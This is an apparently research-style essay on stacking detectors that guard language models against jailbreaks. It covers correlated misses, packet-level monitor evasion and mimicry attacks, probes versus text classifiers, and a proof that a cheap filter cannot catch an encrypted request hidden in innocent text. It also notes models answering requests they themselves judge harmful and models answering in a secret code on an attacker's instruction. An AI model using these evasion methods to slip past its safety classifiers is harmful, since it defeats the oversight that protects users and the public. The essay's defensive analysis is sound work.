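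*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that a cascade could outperform its best stage even without blending. The researchers put various detectors that need little compute in front of a large classifier and tested the combinations on prompts about biological weapons. Some combinations did slightly better than the large classifier alone across a range of false alarm rates. The researchers think this happened because the detectors' errors were uncorrelated. A sensitive first stage would then remove many harmless prompts that the large classifier would have flagged, but few harmful ones. They warn that the gain may disappear if attackers find the first stage easier to fool.

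### When the mistakes overlap

If two detectors have miss rates a and b, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = a × b + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses have correlation r, the share of attacks that both miss is 0.01 + 0.09r. With a correlation of 0.5, parallel layers miss 5.5% of attacks, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. An attack that fools one detector then has a 55% chance of fooling the other, rather than 10%. The table applies the same correlation to misses and to false alarms, at the original thresholds.

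| Correlation | Parallel layers: misses | Parallel layers: false alarms | Cascade: misses | Cascade: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.99% | 19% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 1.89% | 18.1% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.50% | 14.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1% |

When detectors miss the same attacks, parallel layers let more attacks through and a cascade lets fewer through. When they share false alarms, parallel layers raise fewer false alarms overall and a cascade raises more. An operator should therefore look for detectors with different misses for parallel layers and detectors with different false alarms for a cascade. Two detectors can share many false alarms without sharing many misses, and vice versa. The refusal rates of Anthropic's first cascade suggested that its stages shared many false alarms, but those rates don't measure shared misses.

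The fewer attacks each detector misses, the more a small correlation between their misses matters. If two parallel detectors each miss 1% of attacks, and their misses are independent, both miss one attack in 10,000. A correlation of 0.1 raises that to about 11 in 10,000.

A weaker detector can also be the better one to add if its misses are less correlated with those of the existing detector. If detector A misses 10% of attacks, adding a detector that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, leaves 5.5% of attacks undetected. Adding one that misses 20%, but independently of A, leaves only 2% undetected.

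### Why separately built defenses fail together

Engineers who build safety-critical software have studied shared failures since the 1980s. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee proposed a model in which some inputs are harder than others. Two programs may fail independently on any given input and still often fail together, because both tend to fail on the hard ones.

Suppose nine attacks in ten are easy, and each of two detectors misses 3% of them, while each misses 73% of the remaining tenth. Each detector's overall miss rate is 10%. If they err independently on any given attack, both miss 0.09% of the easy attacks and 53% of the hard ones, or 5.4% overall. That is almost the same as a correlation of 0.5, though neither detector has any influence on the other. In general, the model gives

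P(both miss) = (average miss rate)² + variance of the difficulty

where an attack's difficulty is the chance that a detector misses it. The variance can't be negative, so under this model the detectors never do better than independence, and they match it only if all attacks are equally hard.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to programs built by different methods, since different inputs may be hard for each. Their version replaces the variance with a covariance, which can be negative. If the tenth of attacks that is hard for detector A is easy for detector B, and a different tenth is hard for B, only 0.5% of attacks get past both, half the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

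*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies these models to intrusion detection and distinguishes how hard designers try to make defenses differ. Some designers only keep the development teams apart and hope they make different mistakes. Others require different methods, such as using one jailbreak detector on text and another on a model's activations. The most deliberate approach is to make each layer strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others. Anthropic did this with its older pair of classifiers by training the input classifier to block requests that set up a code.

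They also recommend measuring miss rates separately for each type of attack. In the example where the detectors have different hard tenths, the better detector for each type misses only 3%, so the pair misses at most 3%, however much their errors overlap within a type. The overall miss rates, 10% for each detector, would only have shown that the pair misses at most 10%.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

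Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the best-known test of independence. Engineers had proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority of the versions. Because of its cost, it was mostly used in safety-critical systems. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with it again now that language models write code cheaply.

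Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests. For each test, they compared 241 results from each version with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

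Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of tests. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They actually did so on 1,255, and on two of those, eight versions failed. One version from Virginia failed 323 tests, and a version from Irvine failed all of those too. If those two had failed independently, they would usually have had no failures in common.

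The programmers had made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent on paper but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. But versions with the same mistake didn't always fail on the same tests. The cosine error made more than one version fail on the same test only eight times.

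Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. An experiment on one small program written by students can't establish how often versions of larger professional systems fail together. The original paper concluded only that engineers can't calculate the reliability of multiple versions by assuming independence, not that multiple versions are useless. Littlewood and Strigini add that in such experiments, systems with several versions were much more reliable on average than single versions.

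The experiment suggests that if a company trains several jailbreak detectors on the same list of forbidden topics, the detectors may miss the same disguised attacks even though their parameters differ.

### Overlap among security products

Some of the largest measurements of shared misses come from antivirus engines. In *Diversity for Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) submitted 1,599 malware samples, which decoy computers had collected in 2008, to 32 engines every day for up to 30 days. The best engine failed in fewer than 3 of every 10,000 tests, but none caught every sample. They dropped the six weakest engines, which each missed more than 10%, and examined every combination of the other 26. Of the 325 pairs, 80 caught every sample on every day, as did 52% of the groups of three and 87% of the groups of five.

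Those are large gains, but the misses clearly weren't independent. At least one test evaded 14 of the 26 engines. Even if every engine had missed 10% of tests, independent errors would produce an overlap this large in only about one study in 700.

A longer analysis of the same data, *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2012), measured how hard each sample was to detect. The ten best engines caught at least three-quarters of the samples every time. But they missed the hardest ones more than half the time, about as often as the full set of engines did. This is the pattern in Eckhardt and Lee's model, where choosing better detectors removes most misses but leaves the ones they share.

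The study did not measure false alarms, which would have accumulated across engines running in parallel. Some of the 1,599 samples were probably variants of the same malware, so that count overstates the variety of attacks. VirusTotal, the service that ran the engines, also shares samples with all the antivirus companies, which helps slower engines catch up.

Boggs and Stolfo, researchers at Columbia University, pointed out in *ALDR* (2011) that a security product that performs well on its own may add nothing to the ones an organization already has. In a later study, *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth*, Boggs, Du and Stolfo compared more than 40 products that inspect different parts of an attack. They had virtual computers open links from spam e-mails. Some of the linked pages installed malware automatically. For each infection, the researchers kept the e-mail, the web addresses,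 the network traffic and the malicious file, so they could test the products on the same attacks.

They grouped 1,463 infections into 36 clusters with similar e-mails, and counted a cluster as caught only if a product raised an alert for every attack in it. The best antivirus engine caught 29 clusters and the best system for rating web domains caught 22. Together the two caught 33 and missed three, close to the 2.7 they would have missed if their errors were independent. The spam filter SpamAssassin caught all three, and the intrusion detector Snort caught two.

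Across all pairs of products, detections overlapped slightly more than chance would predict, though some pairs overlapped less. Even a slight excess in overlap can let many more attacks through. Boggs and colleagues expect two products that catch 90% and 80% of attacks, with a correlation of 0.2, to catch a little under 98% together. The formula above gives 95.6%, which means the pair misses more than twice as many attacks as an independent pair would.

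The average product caught about 11 of the 36 clusters on the first scan, but about 27 after weeks of repeated scans. A test on old attacks would therefore have overstated how well every product detected them when they were new. The attackers were also sending mass spam with well-known tools. Boggs and colleagues expect domain ratings and spam filters to start failing against attackers who choose specific targets and use new domains.

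Two detectors can appear to overlap less than they do if they record the same attack differently. Asad and Gashi (2022), in *Dynamical analysis of diversity in rule-based open source network intrusion detection systems*, compared Snort with Suricata, another free intrusion detector. They found very few alerts in common, which suggested that the two complemented each other well, but they counted alerts as the same only if details such as the time and the sender's port number matched. Asad, Adhikari and Gashi (2023), in *A perspective–retrospective analysis of diversity*, showed that the programs often report slightly earlier or later parts of the same activity, which explains much of the apparent difference.

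The 2023 study used traffic with known attacks and about 70 sets of detection rules from 2017 to 2020. As the algebra predicts, blocking when either program raised an alert caught the most attacks but caused the most false alarms, while requiring alerts from both caught the fewest attacks and caused the fewest false alarms. In one dataset, the share of attacks that both programs caught rose by more than a third with the 2020 rules, largely because of changes to Snort. An operator therefore can't assume that the overlap between two detectors will stay the same after either one is updated.

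### Probes and text classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic compared a probe with two small text classifiers of different sizes on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human red-teaming. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is high when two detectors rank the exchanges similarly from least to most suspicious. The correlation with the larger classifier was lower for the probe than for the smaller classifier.

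This is encouraging for layered defense, because all three detectors learned from the same kind of training data. The researchers even trained the probe to reproduce scores from another Anthropic text classifier, which might have made it more like the text-based detectors. Reading a model's activations seems to have added information beyond what another reading of the text provided.

Blending two detectors helps more when their scores are less correlated. In the earlier bell-curve example, the sum of two independent scores misses 0.3% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 among harmful requests and among harmless ones, the sum misses 3.3%. At 0.8 it misses 7%, not much better than one detector alone. A difference in correlation may explain why blending the probe with the small classifier worked much better in Anthropic's tests than blending the two text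 classifiers.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the probe and the text classifiers make more independent errors. Their measurement doesn't quite show that, because rank correlation covers all the exchanges, and both detectors may flag most of those easily. Two detectors could rank the easy cases very differently and still miss the same few attacks, or agree closely on the overall order but disagree about cases near the threshold. Counting shared misses directly would avoid this problem.

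Other evidence suggests that safeguards for language models do miss some of the same attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack of seven safeguards tended to let through more attacks than would be expected from the results for each layer separately. Some jailbreaks that work on one company's model also work on another's, so even separately built models seem to share some weaknesses.

### Misses that an attacker can choose

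All these measurements use a fixed set of attacks, but the formulas work for any mix, and the attacker chooses the mix. Littlewood and Strigini still defend the use of probability, because the defender doesn't know what will come next even when attacks are deliberate. They add that the odds change once somebody finds a weakness, because attackers may then exploit it intensively until the defender repairs it.

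In the earlier example, if the same tenth of attacks is hard for both detectors, the pair misses 5.4% of an ordinary mix but 53% when an attacker sends only the hard ones. If a different tenth is hard for each detector, an attacker who sends only the attacks that are hard for one of them gets past the pair 2.2% of the time. Combining detectors with different weaknesses can therefore protect against an attacker who knows which attacks are hard for one of them.

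That protection fails if the attacker finds a type of attack that both detectors usually miss. Suppose one attack in a thousand belongs to a type that each detector misses 90% of the time. This type adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the pair's average miss rate, so an ordinary test set would hardly reveal it. But an attacker who discovers it gets past both detectors 81% of the time.

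An attack designed against all three of He and colleagues' image detectors evaded them, even though attacks on one detector often failed against another. If two detectors miss few of the same attacks in a fixed set, an attacker can't always reuse an attack on one against the other, but this doesn't show how hard it is to design an attack against both.

High overlap is more informative than low overlap because it means an attack that beats one detector often beats the other with no extra work. If 55% of the attacks that fool detector A also fool detector B, an attacker who keeps making new attacks that fool A needs about two, on average, to find one that fools both. At 10%, the attacker needs about ten. Someone who can adapt an attack to both detectors may need fewer.

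The right measure of overlap also depends on the method of attack. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the 13 root name servers at the top of the internet's address system. Guessing a different password for each server would take an attacker about 13 times as much work as guessing one, but exploiting a software flaw shared by all 13 would take hardly any extra work. Similarly, two text classifiers built from related models might resist a disguise that has to be tailored to each, but fail together if both learned to ignore the same kind of text.

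### Counting the misses that detectors share

Anthropic could start with the 7,000 exchanges it has already recorded. Attacks succeeded against its best probe about 1.4% of the time, which would be 98 exchanges. If the text classifier also missed 98 and the misses were independent, the detectors would have only one or two misses in common. With a correlation of 0.5, they would have about 50. The figure for independent misses would be somewhat higher if many of the exchanges contained nothing harmful to catch, but the difference would still be easy to see.

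That count would cover only old attacks. To test the detectors against attackers who adapt, researchers could build two defenses with the same total false alarm rate, one combining a probe with a text classifier and the other combining two text classifiers. Separate teams of similar skill, given the same information about refusals, would then attack each pair and each detector alone. If reading activations makes the probe miss different attacks, the pair with the probe should take much longer to beat than the pair of text classifiers. If both pairs are beaten almost as quickly as a single classifier, the lower correlation on recorded attacks offers little protection against attackers who adapt.

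The researchers would need many teams, and they should count distinct attack methods as well as successful attempts. Otherwise, many variations of one method could make the detectors' misses look far more correlated than they would be across different attackers.

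## Whether a detector understands a request as the model does

Several detectors can miss the same attack because each examines a copy of the data and has to predict what the protected system will do with it. If the prediction is wrong, the detector checks a different message from the one the system acts on. Network security researchers described this problem in the 1990s, and it also arises whenever a language model can understand a request that its detector can't.

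### When the monitor and the target read different data

*Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) examines network intrusion detection systems, which work from copies of passing traffic. Traffic travels in packets, small pieces of data that the receiving computer reassembles. The monitor has to reassemble them too, but it can't be certain how the receiving computer handled each one. Two operating systems may treat the same damaged packet differently, and a computer that runs out of memory discards packets it would normally accept. If the monitor is elsewhere in the network, a packet it sees may never reach the receiving computer.

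An attacker can exploit these differences in two ways. In insertion, the monitor accepts data that the target rejects, and the extra data hides the attack. In evasion, the target accepts data that the monitor rejects or overlooks. Either way, the monitor can have a correct signature for the attack and still miss it, because the text it searches differs from the text the target processes.

Ptacek and Newsham tested four popular products with one well-known attack on web servers. They sent it in plain form and then in unusual forms to a target computer that showed what it had received. The table gives three groups of their tests. In the last group, the target would have rejected the data, so an alarm was a mistake.

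| Product | Plain attack detected | Attack detected in split packets | Mistaken alarms about data the target would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealSecure | 2 of 2 | 0 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| NetRanger | 2 of 2 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 2 |
| SessionWall-3 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 3 |
| Network Flight Recorder | 2 of 2 | 0 of 7 | 3 of 3 |

Networks routinely split packets, so these products had failed at a basic task. Network Flight Recorder, a general monitoring tool that customers could program to detect intrusions, could reassemble some split packets, but its pattern matching still failed on attacks sent that way. SessionWall-3 was the strictest about invalid data and raised no false alarms in the last group. Ptacek and Newsham warn that attackers might exploit strictness too, because a monitor misses any data that it rejects but the target accepts.

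They concluded that a skilled attacker could completely evade every product they tested. Their employer sold security-testing tools and so stood to gain from such findings, but anyone with the products could repeat the scripted tests. Many of the defects were easy to fix, but others had no obvious solution unless the monitor got a second source of information about what the target had accepted.

Ptacek and Newsham also point out that a monitor must track every machine it protects, so it can run out of computing power before any of them does. The monitor then stops checking while the traffic continues, which engineers call failing open. Language model safeguards can also fail open. Anthropic's biological classifiers were off for about a year on its contractor platforms, and the models there kept answering.

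### Rewriting traffic so that it has one meaning

Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, separate the problems that better software can fix from those it can't. A monitor that doesn't reassemble packets correctly needs better code. But better code can't determine how an unfamiliar computer will treat contradictory packets, or whether a packet will reach that computer. An attacker may be able to find out by probing the target, and would then have information that the monitor lacks.

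If the monitor raised an alarm about all ambiguous traffic, many alarms would be false, because a fair amount of harmless traffic is ambiguous. The operator would also learn only that an attack might be under way, not what the attack was.

Handley and colleagues' remedy is a traffic normalizer, a device in the path of incoming traffic that rewrites it to remove ambiguities. If two copies of the same piece of data disagree, for example, the normalizer can keep the first and discard the second, so that the monitor and the target receive the same version. They identified more than 70 such corrections and built a prototype that processed 100,000 packets a second, which suggests that ordinary hardware could keep up with a 100-megabit connection.

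Some unusual packets are legitimate, so correcting them can cause problems. One correction resets a counter that limits how far a packet can travel, which breaks the diagnostic tools that use the counter to trace a route. Other corrections slow connections down. The normalizer also has to store details of every open connection, and an attacker can try to exhaust its memory. It can block traffic, which a passive monitor can't do, but an attacker may be able to use this to make it cut off honest users. Handley and colleagues add that if an attacker controls the computers at both ends of a connection, neither a monitor nor a normalizer can do much to stop them from communicating in code.

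A company could normalize requests to a language model by having a small model restate each one in plain language and passing only the restatement to the guarded model and its detectors. This would remove many disguises, but it would also damage requests whose exact text matters, such as a program to debug or a poem to translate. It would not stop the guarded model from disguising its answer. A model that follows an attacker's instruction to answer in a secret code is much like a computer under the attacker's control, because both ends of the conversation then use a code that the detector may be unable to read.

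### Attacks that fit the definition of normal

A monitor can also read everything correctly and still miss an attack made up of behavior it classifies as normal. Wagner and Soto (2002) call this a mimicry attack in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*. They studied pH, an anomaly detector that ran on the computer it protected. It recorded the requests a program made to the operating system, such as to open or close a file, and learned which sequences of six requests occurred in normal use. It then treated any unfamiliar sequence as a sign of attack.

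Wagner and Soto trained pH on two days of a file server's normal activity and confirmed that it detected an existing attack on the server. They then wrote a program to search for a version of the attack made entirely of familiar runs. It found none at first, because some steps of the attack never occurred in normal use. The researchers replaced those steps with others that would do similar harm, and the program filled the gaps with harmless requests. Within a few hours they had a sequence with no unfamiliar runs, which pH would have missed at any threshold.

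pH recorded the kind of request but not its details, so opening the password file looked the same as opening any other file. Wagner and Soto recommend that designers record more detail and define normal behavior as narrowly as possible. They acknowledge that they tested one attack on one server program with one detector, and that they checked the final sequence with a related detector instead of running the attack on a protected machine. They think this establishes that the risk exists but not how large it is.

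The closest equivalent for a language model is a malicious user asking a dual-use question in the same words an honest virologist would use. A classifier may understand the question as well as the model does and still let it through, and a narrower definition of normal would block the virologist too. Better comprehension doesn't solve this problem, but information about the account or its earlier requests may help.

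### Reading the whole exchange, or the model itself

The two older classifiers each read only half of an exchange. Anthropic's exchange classifier narrows the resulting gap because it can use the question to identify what a disguised answer refers to. Cunningham and colleagues also found that requests scattered through a longer text often become detectable once the model starts to answer, because the model combines the pieces into forms their classifiers had been trained to block.

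But the exchange classifier is still a smaller model than the one it guards. In Anthropic's red-teaming, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 3.5 guarded Claude Opus 4. If Opus can understand a disguised request that Haiku can't, Haiku will miss the attack even when it sees both the request and the response.

A probe avoids much of this difficulty because it doesn't interpret the text separately. It multiplies the guarded model's own activations by learned weights and adds up the results. Anthropic's probe worked best when it used every layer of the model, so the information it needs may be spread across several stages of the model's processing. The activations are the kind of second source that Ptacek and Newsham thought network monitors needed, because they come from the system that will act on the message.

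A probe can still miss an attack, because it learns from examples which activations indicate harm. A new disguise may lead the model to the same harmful answer through activations unlike those in the examples. Wagner and Soto evaded a detector that also ran inside the machine it protected. An adaptive attacker completely evaded one of the probes that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to train the guarded model to resist disguised requests. A detector doesn't need to decode a disguised request that the model won't follow. As with a traffic normalizer, this would make the system less useful to some honest users, because programmers and puzzle writers also send models encoded text.

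### What a disguise costs the attacker

In Anthropic's tests, the extra work of following a disguise cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and to 32.3% in another.

Assuming the model either knows an answer or guesses at random among the four options, it knew about 66% of the answers without a disguise, 32% with the milder disguise and 10% with the harsher one. The milder disguise therefore removed about half of the model's usable knowledge, and the harsher one about 85%. An attacker not trained to recognize errors would have trouble using answers like these, though asking the same question several times and comparing the results might recover some accuracy.

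The experiment covered only two disguises and one model. Neither disguise made the answer unreadable without the question, so the figures don't show how much accuracy a model would lose under a disguise that evades an exchange classifier. The UK AI Security Institute's experts have found jailbreaks that reduce accuracy very little. The same disguise may also reduce accuracy less as models become more capable.

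### A proof about filters that are cheaper than the model

Most detectors use far less computation than the model they guard. In 2025, Ball, Gluch, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three other researchers used this difference to prove that no efficient prompt filter can protect some models. Their main theorem covers filters that run much faster than the model, and it assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take at least a set amount of computation to solve.

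The construction in the proof starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers. Someone who knows the primes can use a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to do the t squarings one after another, and using more computers doesn't help.

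Suppose n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. An outsider squares 2 ten times, modulo 77, and gets 16. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut by dividing the exponent, 2^10 = 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and keeping the remainder, 4. The solution is then 2^4 = 16. In real puzzles, the primes are too large for outsiders to find in a reasonable time.

The proof uses such a puzzle to hide a harmful request inside innocent text. A program that generates text makes random choices between possible words. An encrypted request also looks random, so an attacker can use it to make those choices, and the result will look like any other text from the program. The puzzle's solution is the encryption key. The model in the proof has enough time to recover the encrypted request from the text, solve the puzzle to decrypt it, and carry it out. A much faster filter can't solve the puzzle or even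 tell that the text contains one.

Two other theorems cover more powerful filters, including some that run longer than the model. One assumes one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and the other assumes public-key encryption. But in both, the model has a secret key and actively helps the attacker. The paper also considers filters that rewrite prompts, much as a normalizer rewrites traffic. If a watermark hidden in generated text can survive certain edits, an attacker can use the watermarking method to get a harmful request past a filter that makes only those edits.

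The researchers concede that the model in the main proof is contrived, since they designed it to look for hidden puzzles and solve them. The theorem therefore doesn't show how often a filter will fail on Claude or ChatGPT. They defend contrived examples by citing a 2016 case in which thieves used a flaw that had looked purely theoretical to steal over $60 million through contracts on the Ethereum blockchain.

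The main theorem also covers only prompts, so a detector that reads the answer might still catch the attack. The paper's separate proof about answers matters only when harm is hard to recognize in the answer. Its example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. Working instructions for a known weapon are usually easier to recognize, unless the model disguises them.

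The main theorem would not apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but such a filter would need about as much computation to run. Ball and Gluch also ask how anyone would ensure that the filter was itself safe. That objection is weaker when the danger comes from users, since a company that already trusts its model to talk to the public could also use it to check requests.

### General models as detectors

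In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) used the BELLS benchmark to test whether large general models recognize misuse better than products built to detect it. In early 2025, they gave both kinds of detector 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions of them. They simply asked each general model to classify a prompt as harmful or benign. The table shows some of the results.

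| Detector | Type | Direct harmful requests caught | Harmful requests in jailbreaks caught | Plain harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | General | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| NeMo | Specialized | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera | Specialized | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| Prompt Guard | Specialized | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
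| LLM Guard | Specialized | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

The paper's summary table appears to have the headings for direct requests and jailbreaks swapped. The order here follows the paper's text and its results for each category of harm.

LLM Guard caught most jailbreaks but almost no direct requests for the same harmful information. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that some specialized products flagged every question placed in a familiar jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. These products had learned to recognize the form of a jailbreak rather than the harm in a request. All six general models caught every direct request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none. NeMo, the best of the specialized products, worked by giving detailed instructions to a general model, GPT-3.5.

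The comparison had weaknesses. GPT-4 helped label the prompts, which may have favored it even though the researchers tested it on separate prompts. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard were designed to catch jailbreaks, not direct requests. The ranking also didn't count false alarms about harmless questions in jailbreak form. Mariaccia and colleagues couldn't test the private classifiers that Anthropic and other large companies use.

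*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a later version of the benchmark, tested 33 detectors from 17 developers. On direct requests, the best specialized detectors now matched the best general models. Qwen3Guard, with 8 billion parameters, caught 94.9% of harmful requests, flagged no harmless ones and took about a fifth of a second. The best general model caught 93.5% and took more than three times as long. A small model can therefore recognize harm about as well as a large one when nobody has disguised the request.

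General models kept an advantage on jailbreaks, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. On harmless questions in jailbreak form, the median false alarm rate was 50.4% for specialized detectors and 14.2% for general models. Lakera's detector caught 95.3% of the harmful jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. Two specialized detectors caught prompt injection better than every general model, though the general models had been asked to look for harm, not injected instructions.

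More capable models didn't consistently catch more jailbreaks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 77.7%, about the same as Sonnet 4.5, but its false alarm rate was 14.4%, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5.2 but also caught fewer attacks (86.4% against 90.5%). None of these models is among today's strongest, but the results give little reason to expect a better general model to automatically miss fewer attacks.

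Seventeen of the 19 detectors tested on one group of disguises caught less than half of the harmful requests, and the median detection rate was under 12%. Waibl and colleagues didn't check whether any model could understand these requests well enough to answer them. Missing a disguised request does no harm if the guarded model can't understand it either. Neither version of BELLS separately counts the dangerous misses, where the guarded model can understand a request that the detector can't.

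The benchmark also offers some evidence about rewriting requests. In an early run, a small Mistral model caught about 97% of harmful prompts, a suspiciously high score. Another model based on Mistral's had written some of those prompts, and the researchers suspected that the detector was responding to that model's style. They had other models paraphrase those 380 prompts, and the Mistral detector's score fell to 94%, while no other detector's score changed much. Paraphrasing seems to have removed a misleading signal and left the harm recognizable. But paraphrasing longer answers sometimes changed their exact meaning, which would be a serious defect in a service that rewrote its users' requests.

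### Recognizing harm and acting on it

Using the guarded model as its own detector would remove any difference in ability between the two. But Mariaccia and colleagues found that models often fail to act on their own judgment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses were inconsistent with its own classifications on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large's on more than half. These figures include requests that a model answered despite classifying them as harmful when asked separately, as well as requests that it classified as harmless but refused. Most of the cases the researchers emphasize are of the first kind.

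These models understood the request well enough to classify it, so a second reading could have stopped some harmful answers without a better detector. A commenter on the researchers' post points out that having a model monitor itself roughly doubles the computation. A cascade could reduce the computation, but its lighter first stage could miss the disguised requests that the second reading is meant to catch.

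Self-checking also has a weakness that a separate detector may not share, because the same jailbreak that gets a model to answer a request may get it to classify the request as harmless. A fresh copy of the model that treats the conversation as material to judge, not as instructions to follow, should be harder to mislead, but its input would still include the attacker's text.

### When another layer helps

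Suppose a guarded model can understand requests in a disguise that no small text classifier can read, and 5% of attacks use it. Each classifier misses all of those attacks and independently misses 10% of the others. One classifier then misses 14.5% of attacks, two together miss about 6%, and three miss 5.1%. A fourth lowers that only to 5.01%, because none of the classifiers can read the disguised attacks.

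If the fourth layer is a probe that misses 30% of every kind of attack, including the disguised ones, the total miss rate falls from 5.1% to about 1.5%. This happens even though the probe is much worse than the classifiers on ordinary attacks. If an attacker uses only the disguise, any number of text classifiers would miss every attempt, but the probe would stop 70% of them until the attacker learned to evade it too.

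Another classifier of similar size, reading the same text, will mostly have the same gap in understanding relative to the guarded model. A layer can narrow that gap by reading the guarded model's activations, reading parts of the exchange that the other layers don't see, or using a model that understands as much as the guarded one. Combining large models may also help a little. In a small trial by the BELLS researchers, a vote among three general models caught 94% of harmful prompts, compared with 90% for the best single model. The trial used only 100 prompts, which is too few to establish a difference of that size.

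A company could measure the gap without using any dangerous material. It could disguise ordinary science questions, record how often the guarded model answers them correctly, and ask the smaller model behind each text classifier what the questions are about. To test a probe, it could train one to recognize a harmless subject, such as geology, and check whether the probe still does so when the questions are disguised. The company should first add to the detectors' training the disguises that the guarded model handles well and the detectors don't.

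## Whether intrusion detection failed, and how far the comparison holds

For decades, operators of intrusion detection systems have dealt with rare attacks, false alarms, attacks that several detectors all miss, and traffic that the systems misinterpret. In June 2003 Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology purchases, declared that the systems had failed. If Gartner was right and jailbreak detectors have the same weaknesses, companies should expect little from these detectors.

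### Gartner's judgment and what followed

Gartner analyst Richard Stiennon called intrusion detection systems "a market failure" and predicted they would be obsolete by 2005. His four complaints, listed in Bekker's *Gartner* (2003), were that the systems raised false alarms and missed attacks, added to the monitoring work of technical staff, required laborious incident response, and couldn't keep up with traffic faster than 600 megabits a second. According to CRN's *Intrusion-Detection Systems Earn Failing Grades*, Gartner said the systems didn't add the extra layer of security vendors had promised, and told companies to buy firewalls that inspect the content of traffic and block attacks themselves.

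The first of these complaints is about accuracy, two are about labor, and one is about speed. Gartner was therefore mainly arguing that the systems weren't worth what they cost to run, which can be true even of a detector that catches many attacks.

Vendors were already moving toward intrusion prevention, which blocks traffic instead of just raising an alarm. But in 2004, SC Media's *IDS and Gartner* reported that some customers didn't trust the new products enough to let them block anything. A Symantec manager said large banks worried about accidentally stopping a second of processing worth a million dollars. As a compromise, NFR Security planned for its product to drop traffic that matched a known threat and leave unfamiliar cases to an analyst.

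Stiennon's forecast was partly right. By 2019 firewalls were absorbing intrusion detection and prevention at the edge of the network, according to Gartner's own *Market Guide for Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Lawson and Watts, 2019). But the same guide rated the technology as the most effective at detection in network security, 14 years after Gartner had expected it to be obsolete. The Pentagon considered dropping intrusion detection from its spending priorities and decided against it, a consultant told Dark Reading's *Was Gartner the IDS Market's Terminator?*

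Gartner's advice also changed. In 2014 one of its analysts recommended moving money out of anti-malware, intrusion prevention and encryption and into faster detection and response, according to Rapid7 (2014), a company that sells detection products. By then detection had expanded well beyond network sensors. Central systems collected alarms and logs from many sources and looked for connections between them. Endpoint detection software recorded what programs did on each computer, so that analysts could investigate an alarm and cut off an infected machine. The failure was mostly in stand-alone products that left their owners to sort through the alarms. Even with better tools, someone still had to act, as the theft at Target had shown in 2013.

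### How intrusions come to light now

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes yearly figures from the break-ins it investigates. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers 2025 and gives separate figures for ransomware cases, in which attackers lock an organization's files and demand payment.

| Who first revealed the intrusion | All cases, 2024 | All cases, 2025 | Ransomware cases, 2025 |
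|---|---|---|---|
| The organization itself | 43% | 52% | 41% |
| An outside party | 43% | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 14% | 44% |

Ransomware attackers have to announce themselves to get paid. Of the cases that attackers did not announce, organizations found 60% themselves in 2025, up from 50% in 2024.

The median intrusion lasted 14 days before anyone discovered it, up from 11 days in 2024 but far below the 146 days that the website Fixed Intel gives for 2015. The long-term fall may be partly due to ransomware, since ransomware attackers reveal themselves. Spies stay hidden much longer, with a median of 122 days. Intrusions involving the stealthy program BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. Attackers install it on network equipment that can't run endpoint detection software. Organizations that delete their logs after 90 days can't find out how the attackers got in.

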